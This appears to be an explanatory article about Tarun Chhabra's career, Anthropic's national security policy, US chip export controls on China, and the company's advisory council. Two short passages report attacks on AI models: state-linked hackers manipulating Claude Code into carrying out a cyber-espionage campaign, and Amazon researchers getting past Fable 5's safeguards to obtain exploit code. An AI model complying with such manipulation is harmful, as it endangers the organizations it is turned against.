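# Anthropic's national security leadership: Tarun Chhabra and the advisory council

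## Tarun Chhabra's career and his job at Anthropic

Tarun Chhabra is an American lawyer and former White House official who joined Anthropic in 2025 as its head of national security policy. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. From 2021 to 2025, Chhabra worked on technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates US foreign, defense and security policy across departments.

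An AI company has several reasons to employ someone with that background. Governments decide who may buy the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Military and intelligence agencies are customers. A model that programs well can help attackers break into networks as well as help engineers defend them, so the company has to work out how its products could be misused, preferably with officials who know the threats. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Chhabra said AI developers have a duty to show policymakers, the military and the intelligence agencies where the technology is going, while leaving doctrine and planning to the government.

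### From speeches to semiconductors

Chhabra grew up in Shreveport, Louisiana, and studied at Stanford, Oxford and Harvard Law School. He was first interested in the Cold War and post-communist societies, and he spent a year in Moscow after college. According to *Tarun Chhabra*, a biography from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center, he worked in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and then wrote speeches for Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel from 2013 to 2015. He moved to President Obama's National Security Council, first as director for human rights and national security and then, from 2016 to 2017, as director for strategic planning.

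None of these jobs had much to do with chips. Chhabra came to technology through his work on China. After leaving government in 2017, he directed a project on international order at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings' *Tarun Chhabra* records that he also co-led Global China, a program on the consequences of China's growing influence. His co-leader was Rush Doshi, a China scholar who also went on to Biden's NSC. Chhabra was then a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank founded in 2019.

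Two pieces from early 2020 give a fair idea of his thinking before he returned to government. *Agile Alliances*, a CSET report he wrote with Andrew Imbrie and other colleagues, argued that the United States could not shape AI alone and should work with other democracies to defend against its use for repression, pool research resources, and promote AI that respects human rights. "The Left Should Play the China Card," a *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Scott Moore and Dominic Tierney for progressives wary of a new cold war, argued that foreign rivalry can drive domestic reform.

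President-elect Biden named Chhabra to the National Security Council in January 2021 as senior director for technology and national security. He later became deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. The Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, credits him with leading the development of US policy on export controls, inbound and outbound investment controls, data security and foreign communications technology, and with the related diplomacy.

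### The controls and how they work

The Commerce Department writes export rules and the Treasury writes investment rules. The NSC does not write regulations, but its staff bring the departments together, settle disputes or pass them upward, and put choices before the president. Several people can claim part of the credit for the result. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cites a description of Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, as "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

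Those restrictions date from October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls are rules that ban the sale of listed technology to certain countries or companies, or require a license for it. Anyone shipping a chip to China needed a license if the chip exceeded two thresholds, one for how fast it calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and officials would refuse the license by default. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American software or equipment. Without that clause it would have achieved little, because Nvidia designs its AI chips in California but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them.

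Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the data-exchange threshold. Commerce dropped that threshold a year later.

The other half of the October 2022 rules targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. Suppliers needed a license to send American tools to Chinese plants making advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly the 14- and 16-nanometer generation and anything newer. American citizens and residents also needed a license to support production at those plants. Chipmaking machines require constant attention from specialists, so a plant that has the equipment can still struggle without them.

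But American companies do not make everything a chip plant needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron compete directly with American toolmakers. If the United States had acted alone for long, Chinese plants would have bought more from Japan and the Netherlands, and American companies would have lost the sales for nothing. After months of talks, the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require licenses for 23 kinds of equipment that July. The Dutch government was already withholding ASML's most advanced machines, and in September it began to require licenses for some of the next most advanced ones. By then nearly a year had passed since the American rules, and Chinese chipmakers had used the time to stock up on equipment.

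Biden then ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect on January 2, 2025. They ban some investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum computing or AI, and require investors to report others. Whether an AI investment is banned depends partly on the system's purpose (investors may not fund one meant for military use or mass surveillance) and partly on how much compute was used to train it. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that cyber capabilities were a focus of these restrictions. He reasoned that Chinese cloud companies already sell computing and security services to the state's security agencies, and would naturally sell them AI too.

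Commerce issued the rule on connected vehicles in January 2025 under a different power, a 2019 order by President Trump that lets the department block foreign communications technology that poses a security risk. The rule bars companies from importing or selling passenger cars whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from firms tied to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the ban on connectivity hardware with model year 2030. A modern car carries cameras, microphones and a permanent data link, and whoever writes its software updates can change how it drives.

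### His own account of the work

In the ChinaTalk interview, Chhabra said that allied governments struggle to coordinate their own departments. Trade ministries worry about lost market share and Chinese retaliation, defense and intelligence services see a threat, and diplomats want to protect the wider relationship. In his experience, only the leader's office could bring them together, so the White House had to deal with those offices directly. Moving first also helped, because a presidential decision showed allies that Washington was serious. He saw Japan, South Korea, India and Australia building their own coordinating offices in those years.

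The host, Jordan Schneider, complained about the slow rollout of the controls and asked whether lawyers were to blame. Chhabra did not think they were. He said the pace depended on bargaining between industry and national security interests, which worked badly when one of the parties was missing. Before there was an official whose whole job was technology competition, trade and general diplomacy tended to take priority by default. On whether the government could have done more, faster, he said "of course the answer is yes." He credited Matt Pottinger, who had started the work at Trump's first NSC, and said he was proudest of the bipartisan consensus behind it.

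Chhabra was describing his own record to an interviewer with whom he said he was in "violent agreement" about the value of the controls. His account of how governments work is plausible, but he gave less detail about particular delays and did not explain why closing the A800 gap took a year. The consensus was narrower than he suggested. It held for the 2022 controls, but the Trump administration rescinded a later Biden rule on chip exports, as the Washington Examiner noted, although Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls.

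### The post at Anthropic

Chhabra had joined Anthropic by the end of May 2025. The best public description of his job comes from the company's job advertisements. According to one for a manager to work beside him, the head of national security policy handles outside engagements, strategic positioning and final decisions, while the manager runs the team from day to day.

The team works on both government policy and Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's job advertisement *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber* seeks a specialist, reporting to the team's head, to be the company's main voice on cyber policy with Congress, federal agencies and allied governments. The same person helps set Anthropic's rules on hacking misuse and on disclosing software flaws that its models discover, and turns its technical testers' findings into policy proposals. Candidates need a current or recent top-secret clearance,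 and the salary ranges from $295,000 to $345,000. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* (2026), a more general advertisement that appeared on March 2, 2026, lists duties that include strategies for using AI to protect the "geopolitical strength and competitiveness" of the United States and its democratic allies. Anthropic is fairly open here about taking a side between countries.

A different team sells Claude to the government. The cyber job advertisement lists public sector sales staff as colleagues to work with, alongside lawyers and researchers. The two teams' work must overlap a good deal, because an official who hears from Anthropic about AI policy may also be deciding whether to give it a contract. The company also has an advisory council of former senators and security officials, announced in August 2025.

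Anthropic had another NSC veteran in this line of work before Chhabra. SCAI's *Michael Sellitto*, a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, lists Sellitto as head of geopolitics and security. He was a director for cybersecurity policy at the NSC from 2015 to 2018 and then helped set up Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Chhabra is a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center on Stanford's campus.

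### Objections to the move

Critics on opposing sides objected to Anthropic's hiring of Chhabra. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported that officials at a White House meeting had complained about the company hiring Biden staff, and named Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. The officials already saw Anthropic as an obstacle to their AI policy. In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same complaint on social media to an audience of tens of millions, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that shares his view.

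Critics on the left object to officials moving between government and the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 14 former senior Biden officials at Anthropic, including Chhabra, and 22 at OpenAI. The group argues that their inside knowledge helps companies win contracts and soften regulation, and that a future Democratic administration should keep them out of high office. It also reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid outside firms another $1.54 million. One of those firms, Ballard Partners, has ties to Trump, which weakens the idea that Anthropic is a refuge for Democrats.

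Federal ethics law only partly restricts moves like this one. Former officials may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific contract, license or lawsuit they personally handled in office, and senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving. The lifetime ban does not cover general regulations, such as the October 2022 chip rules, because they have no specific parties. Someone who worked on those rules may therefore advise a company on chip policy immediately and lobby former colleagues about it after a year. The Revolving Door Project does not allege that Chhabra broke any rule.

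His views on chips predate the job, since he was working on the controls in 2022. They also suit Anthropic, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. That overlap is a reason to judge his arguments on their merits and not on his former title.

### Cuéllar's appointment and Chhabra's position now

Anthropic knew about the partisan problem early. The Information reported that in June 2025 the company nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, then changed its mind and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

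On August 4, 2026, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and government relationships worldwide. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, until July 2026. He also co-led a California working group on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. To take the job, he gave up the seat he had held since January on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the company's board.

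He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and manages relations with the US government, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). Those relations were poor. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company's technology earlier in the year, and the administration had then used an export control order to temporarily stop Anthropic from selling its two strongest models to foreigners. The company's spokesperson presented Cuéllar as a consensus builder. His friend Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, expected him to be "open-minded" toward the administration. But Cuéllar, who served under Obama, is another veteran of a Democratic White House.

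Neither the company's announcement nor the Reuters report mentions Chhabra. National security policy falls within the remit Anthropic described, so his team most likely now reports to Cuéllar, directly or through someone else, but the company has not said so. His title is also slightly uncertain. The USCC's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*, a biography from the commission that advises Congress on China, gave it as head of national security policy in February 2026. In August the Revolving Door Project still listed him among Anthropic's hires but did not give his title.

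## The case Chhabra and Anthropic make on chips, models and China

Chhabra's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* is the fullest public statement of Anthropic's case on China. He presented it for the company to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on December 2, 2025. He mainly argued that access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them is the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up in AI.

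He divided the rivalry into three contests: building the most capable models, spreading a country's AI products abroad, and using AI at home, above all in the military and intelligence agencies. A country could build the best models and still lose if its companies and armed forces were slow to use them.

Building frontier models takes electricity, skilled people and compute. Chhabra conceded that China is strong in the first two. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and keeps a reserve margin of 80 to 100 percent, against about 15 percent on American regional grids. It also produces far more science and engineering graduates. Its manufacturing and defense industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. These industries could leave it better placed to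 exploit powerful AI in a war.

That leaves compute, where by his figures the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Chinese plants struggled to mass-produce 7-nanometer or more advanced chips because they could not buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. The United States can do little about how many engineers or power stations China has, but it can work with its allies to block sales of chips and chipmaking tools.

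To show that the danger was real, Chhabra described a spying campaign that Anthropic had detected that September. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, into attacking about 30 organizations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The campaign is good evidence of the danger, but it does little to support his case for chip controls, because the hackers used an American model and the controls would not have stopped them.

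He also said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough, and that its talks with allies had failed to stop Chinese companies from stockpiling equipment. He did not say which delays he had argued against while he worked there. The criticism suited a Republican-led Senate and a Trump administration that Anthropic wanted to persuade.

### A lead that will not last

Chhabra does not think export controls can stop China from making its own chips. In the September 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he summed up Chinese industrial strategy as "buy it until you can make it." Once China can make a product, he said, it pushes out the American supplier and uses subsidies to go after that supplier's world market. He also accepted that Nvidia's software would not tie Chinese companies to its chips permanently. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips and Google trains on its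 own, so a determined state could probably do without Nvidia too.

The controls therefore delay China, and their value depends on what happens during the delay. Much of the disagreement about chips is about how soon powerful AI will come. Chhabra expected AI to reach transformative capabilities within about three years, and thought even a 60 or 70 percent chance of that was reason enough to prepare. If he is right, a lead during those years is worth a great deal of lost revenue. If AI develops more slowly, the United States will have given up a large market to delay a competitor that catches up anyway.

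Anthropic's leaders held these views independently of Chhabra. In March 2025 the company sent the White House its recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan. It predicted very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Chhabra was at Anthropic by the end of May, but it is not clear whether he had started by March. The plan the White House published in July took a similar position on chips and chipmaking tools.

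### What became of his four recommendations

Chhabra's first request to the Senate was to keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its best, out of China, along with chips close to them in performance, such as the H200. Trump approved H200 sales to China six days later. David Feith, who supports the controls, held Chhabra's old title of senior director at the NSC under Trump. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told senators in June that the Commerce Department had attached fairly strict conditions to H200 licenses, and that China had received none of the chips as of April. He thought Beijing might be as responsible for this as Washington. Some Chinese officials may have wanted to force their companies to use Huawei's chips, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells.

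Chinese companies were also getting better chips by other routes. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden rule in May 2025, it apparently left a gap that let Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore buy servers full of Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department didn't issue guidance against this until May 31, 2026. Feith also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, roughly 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

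Chhabra wanted Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools and to stop supplying Chinese chip plants with parts and repairs. He considered tool restrictions the most durable form of control, because companies can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, while a full set of chipmaking machines gives a country lasting production capacity and is very hard to copy. He had little success. According to Feith, negotiations with the allies had produced no results by June 2026, and China was still buying enormous volumes of equipment. The administration had also shelved a rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Feith urged the senators to pass a package of bills. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on tools, and the AI Overwatch Act would write limits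 on chip exports into law.

His third recommendation was about remote access. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data center, or use an American model over the internet, without shipping anything to China. The Biden administration issued a restriction on rented chips in its final days. The Trump administration undid it and, as Feith told senators in June 2026, had not yet offered a replacement. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill he supported, would extend export controls to chips rented through the cloud.

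Chhabra also wanted limits on access to AI models. Anthropic had already restricted access to its own in September 2025, when it barred companies majority-owned by entities based in China or other unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. It had never sold Claude in China, but Chinese companies were using it through subsidiaries in other countries. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and work with the security services. He told ChinaTalk that they could also use Claude to build products that compete with American ones, and that distillation is harder to detect among customers who send huge numbers of requests. He said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier developer had gone as far, and he asked the government to consider industry-wide restrictions.

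Finally, Chhabra proposed voluntary standards for "trusted AI," which the United States would develop with its allies. As a first step, developers would test models before release and publish the results, which leading Chinese labs did not commonly do. He expected the standards to make allied countries prefer American models. The proposal is therefore partly a trade policy, and Anthropic would benefit if it worked.

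He developed the idea on February 17, 2026, before the commission that advises Congress on China. Chhabra (2026), in *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra*, called India the most important "swing state" in the technology competition. He did not expect India to build frontier models soon, but thought it could set the pattern for how the developing world uses AI. He suggested that Washington and New Delhi agree on criteria that would exclude AI vendors controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. He also suggested that they align their bans on Chinese cars, telecoms equipment and other connected products, which would create a shared market of nearly 1.8 billion people. To receive advanced technology, India would need export controls strict enough to keep that technology from reaching China.

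The agenda for that hearing, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *India, China, and the Balance of Power in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), and the title page of his testimony list him only as a Hoover fellow. The commission's biography also included his Anthropic job, which matters because Anthropic would benefit from an Indian market closed to Chinese AI.

By late 2026, the closest thing to a shared standard was an industry effort to grade the severity of attacks on models' safeguards. The effort grew out of Anthropic's trouble with the government in June.

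### The case against the controls

Nvidia has the most to lose from chip controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the restrictions had motivated Chinese competitors and brought them government support. Lost sales also mean less money for research. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, saying he wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

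Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, examined these arguments at the same hearing as Chhabra. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, favors controls but has often criticized how the government carried them out. He found real evidence that controls motivate China. After the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, Chinese leaders made self-reliance in technology far more urgent. The memory chip maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, although no significant controls yet applied to it. The effort occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

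But China's desire to make its own chipmaking equipment does not guarantee that it can. Allen pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, and the machines that make them, without any American export controls to spur it on. It has made less progress with chipmaking equipment, which is much more complex. He concluded that controls had helped Chinese companies at some times and hindered them at others. On lost sales, he argued that the controls on tools mainly changed who bought what, with China buying more equipment for older kinds of chips and plants elsewhere buying the advanced machines. That argument applies less well to Nvidia, which lost Chinese customers to Huawei.

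Lutnick's argument also has a problem, because a government that discourages its companies from buying American chips is unlikely to let them become dependent on those chips. Beijing's apparent reluctance to let Chinese companies buy the H200 fits Chhabra's account better, and suggests that refusing to sell the chip would have cost Nvidia less than the company feared.

Anthropic has a clear commercial interest, because Chinese labs offer cheap alternatives to Claude and compete with Anthropic for chips and customers. The ownership ban is some evidence of sincerity, because it cost Anthropic money. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the loss would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic was growing fast enough to afford that, and it also benefits commercially from keeping Chinese competitors from copying Claude.

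The campaign has also made enemies for Anthropic in China. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published by the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked the company's May 14 policy paper, which urged Washington to take tougher measures. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translated a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. That view may appeal to people in the countries where Chhabra hopes American AI will prevail.

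### The evidence on compute and models

Chhabra was right that China is short of compute, as leaders of Chinese AI companies have said. Allen quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in May 2025. Feith said in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

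Chhabra's figures, with American chips four times as good and a hundred times as numerous, would give them 400 times the total computing power. Feith cited a later estimate that gives a much smaller ratio, between 43 and 111. It combines quality and quantity, and puts 2026 production at the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. That gap is still enormous, but production figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad, so the gap in compute they can use is smaller.

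The gap between models is smaller still. At the Aspen Security Forum on July 15, 2026, Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months on average across models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). That is a modest lead for a country with so much more compute. The best Chinese models may have been closer than the average. Two days later, Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described the Chinese lab Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

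Chhabra blames distillation for shortening the American lead. At Aspen he said that virtually all of China's leading labs were distilling American models and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week in response. Without distillation, he said, the lead would be a year to 18 months. Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate, and skilled Chinese engineers, smuggled chips and rented chips could also have helped narrow the lead. If leaks explain most of the narrowing, the controls need better enforcement, but if engineering does, compute matters less than Chhabra claims.

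Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are getting around the controls. If smuggled chips really make up about a third of China's compute, the controls have been much weaker in practice than on paper. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centers abroad, as far away as Virginia, according to Feith. He also said that the White House had recognized the distillation problem in a public memo in April 2026 but had done nothing to counter it.

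Critics of the controls can answer that Chinese labs keep releasing new models despite them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and DeepSeek had followed with V4.1-Flash by mid-September, as Zhang noted. But good models do not prove that Chinese hardware is catching up, since the labs may have used Nvidia chips. Feith pointed out in June that Huawei's latest chip was still behind an Nvidia chip from 2022. It is hard to say whether the controls have sped up China's own chipmaking, because Beijing wanted domestic chips anyway. On balance, the evidence supports controls as a way to slow China down, with less support for the idea that they can secure a long lead, at least with enforcement as loose as it has been.

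### The export controls on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic. On June 9 the company had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was meant for trusted partners working on cyber defense. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Chhabra had asked for limits on companies from China and other countries of concern, but this order also covered citizens of allied countries.

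The concern began with researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models produced the same demonstration in later tests. One was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, so the order may have denied foreigners a capability that they could already get from China.

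Officials disagreed. They had taken Amazon's report to Anthropic's leaders and felt dismissed, according to Axios (2026). Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, Seth (2026) reported in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

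Trump soon softened his position. When Axios asked whether he saw Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a threat to national security, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He said that Anthropic had responded responsibly and that he did not want to shut it down, because the United States was beating China "by a lot." But he did not rule out using emergency powers over the company.

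On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious attacks on their safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research. These commitments are voluntary, and the company asked for regulation that would apply equally to its competitors.

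## The advisory council and Claude's use in government

On August 27, 2025, Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of eleven people, nearly all of them former officials or congressional advisers. The company had been supplying Claude to national security agencies for more than a year, and Chhabra had been running its national security policy since the spring.

Anthropic (2025) gave the council three tasks. The first was to help find and develop uses of AI that strengthen the United States and its close allies, in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. The second was to help the company deepen its partnerships with public institutions. The third was to support industry standards meant to start a "race to the top" in responsible national security work. Much of this is close to business development, although the standards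 would also affect Anthropic's competitors.

### The eleven members

Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reprinted the company's biographies of the founding members. All the posts below are former ones except Fontaine's position at his think tank.

| Background | Member | Most relevant post |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Roy Blunt | Republican senator for Missouri, on the Select Committee on Intelligence |
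| Congress | Jon Tester | Democratic senator for Montana, chairman of the subcommittee that funds defense |
| Congress | Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson |
| Congress | Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer |
| Defense | Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense in Trump's first term |
| Defense | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
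| Intelligence | David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA |
| Intelligence | Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Energy and nuclear weapons | Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration in Trump's first term |
| Energy and nuclear weapons | Jill Hruby | Head of the same agency under Biden |
| Law | Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under Biden |

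Judging by their main jobs, five members come from the Republican side and five from the Democratic side, while Luber spent 38 years as a civil servant. That balance was useful to Anthropic, whose hiring of Biden officials had annoyed the White House. Several members also had business interests close to the council's work. Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a large defense contractor, and Blunt sat on the board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company.

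When they joined the council, Hodges and Kuiken were also commissioners of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which heard Chhabra's testimony on India the following February. The overlap is another reason the hearing agenda should have listed his Anthropic job.

Very little is public about how the council works. Anthropic has not published a charter or said whether members receive pay or equity, how often they meet, or whom in the company they advise. Nothing suggests that they can veto a contract or a product. Anthropic promised to name more members "in the coming months," but no later appointments appear to be public. There is also no public account of advice the council has given, including on the Pentagon dispute, where several members would have had relevant experience.

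### The Trust, and Fontaine's two roles

Unlike the council, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has formal power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Trust exists to hold the company to that purpose. It has a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board, and it advises the directors and executives.

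Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July. The Trust has five seats, but only four were filled when the company went public in November 2026.

Fontaine is the only person on both bodies. He advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, worked at the State Department and the NSC, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. He became a trustee in June 2025, two months before he joined the council. Anthropic explained his appointment as a trustee by citing AI's growing effect on national security, and Buddy Shah, then the Trust's chair, said Fontaine's experience would help guide the company.

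Fontaine's two roles are in tension because he helps choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's managers, while also helping those managers find government uses for Claude. If a military contract went badly, the board would have to decide how to respond, and Fontaine might have both advised on the contract and helped pick the directors judging it. But a trustee who knows how the Pentagon works may also notice a bad deal sooner. Anthropic could address part of the concern by disclosing whether it pays him for the council work, since the ban on trustees holding a financial stake is one of the main arguments for their independence.

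### Joining the establishment or buying access

Critics on the left see Fontaine as a sign that Anthropic is part of the national security establishment. In Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), Jacob Davis pointed to Fontaine's think tank and his post at the Trilateral Commission, a private club of senior officials, executives and academics from North America, Europe and Asia. Davis argued that Anthropic, the national security establishment and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) are converging. He thought the choice of trustees showed what the company means by the interests of humanity.

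Affiliations are fairly weak evidence, because they don't show which directors Fontaine has backed or what he has opposed. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic let the Pentagon blacklist it in 2026 over limits on Claude. But Davis is right that the company is close to the security agencies, and Anthropic does little to hide it. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive wrote that the company had sought out defense and intelligence work because he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

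In *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, Luke James of Tom's Hardware saw the council as a way for Anthropic to secure a place in a rich market and gain steady contracts, priority access to chips and a say in government standards. He also warned that ties to the Pentagon could put off some users and bring political complications.

The contracts predated the council, however. In July 2025, Anthropic had announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and its models were already running on classified networks. The company got its computing power mainly from Amazon and Google. The council may have helped with later deals, but there is no public evidence that it did.

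Reuters noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council. But OpenAI had gone further in one respect by appointing Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the NSA, to its board in 2024.

### Civilian agencies

Two weeks before announcing the council, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. OpenAI had made a similar offer to executive agencies a week earlier. A price this low lets a company get staff used to its product before charging full price.

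Anthropic has now begun charging public bodies properly for Claude, at 40 percent off list prices. The discount is part of an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. Anthropic announced it on October 27 in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). The discount also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and requires no minimum spend. Anthropic put the expected savings at $1 billion but didn't say over how many years. If that figure counts only the discount, governments would be paying $1.5 billion for Claude that would cost $2.5 billion at list prices.

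Anthropic counted about 500 federal, state and local organizations using Claude. It reported that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year, even though President Trump had ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's products. It gave no absolute usage numbers, so the growth may have started from a very low base.

Much of the work is mundane and involves backlogs, forms, and old, undocumented code. Utah gave Claude's programming tool to 34 developers in 10 state agencies for four weeks, and 71 percent of them reported saving at least 20 hours, roughly an eighth of their working time. A state IT developer moved nearly 900 API methods (functions that other programs can call) to a new framework in two days instead of the planned month. A federal security team used the Mythos model to find and fix a flaw that human testers had missed a month earlier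 and that could have let attackers take over a critical system.

Anthropic chose these cases, and most of the customers are anonymous. The Utah developers estimated their own savings, and Anthropic described no comparison group. The examples are good evidence that Claude can do this work, but much weaker evidence of how much money a typical agency would save.

To handle sensitive data, a cloud product needs security approval from a federal program called FedRAMP. Claude for Government has approval at the High level, the strictest for unclassified data. Agencies that want to build their own tools can also use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

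The sales team has become more senior as the business has grown. Teresa Carlson, who built Amazon's government cloud business, became global head of public sector in July 2026, as Petersen (2026) reported in *Teresa Carlson Joins Anthropic as Public Sector Head*. Joel Meyer, the head of federal civilian sales, is another former NSC director who later worked on strategy at the Department of Homeland Security, according to CSET's *Joel Meyer*.

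### Help with cyber defense

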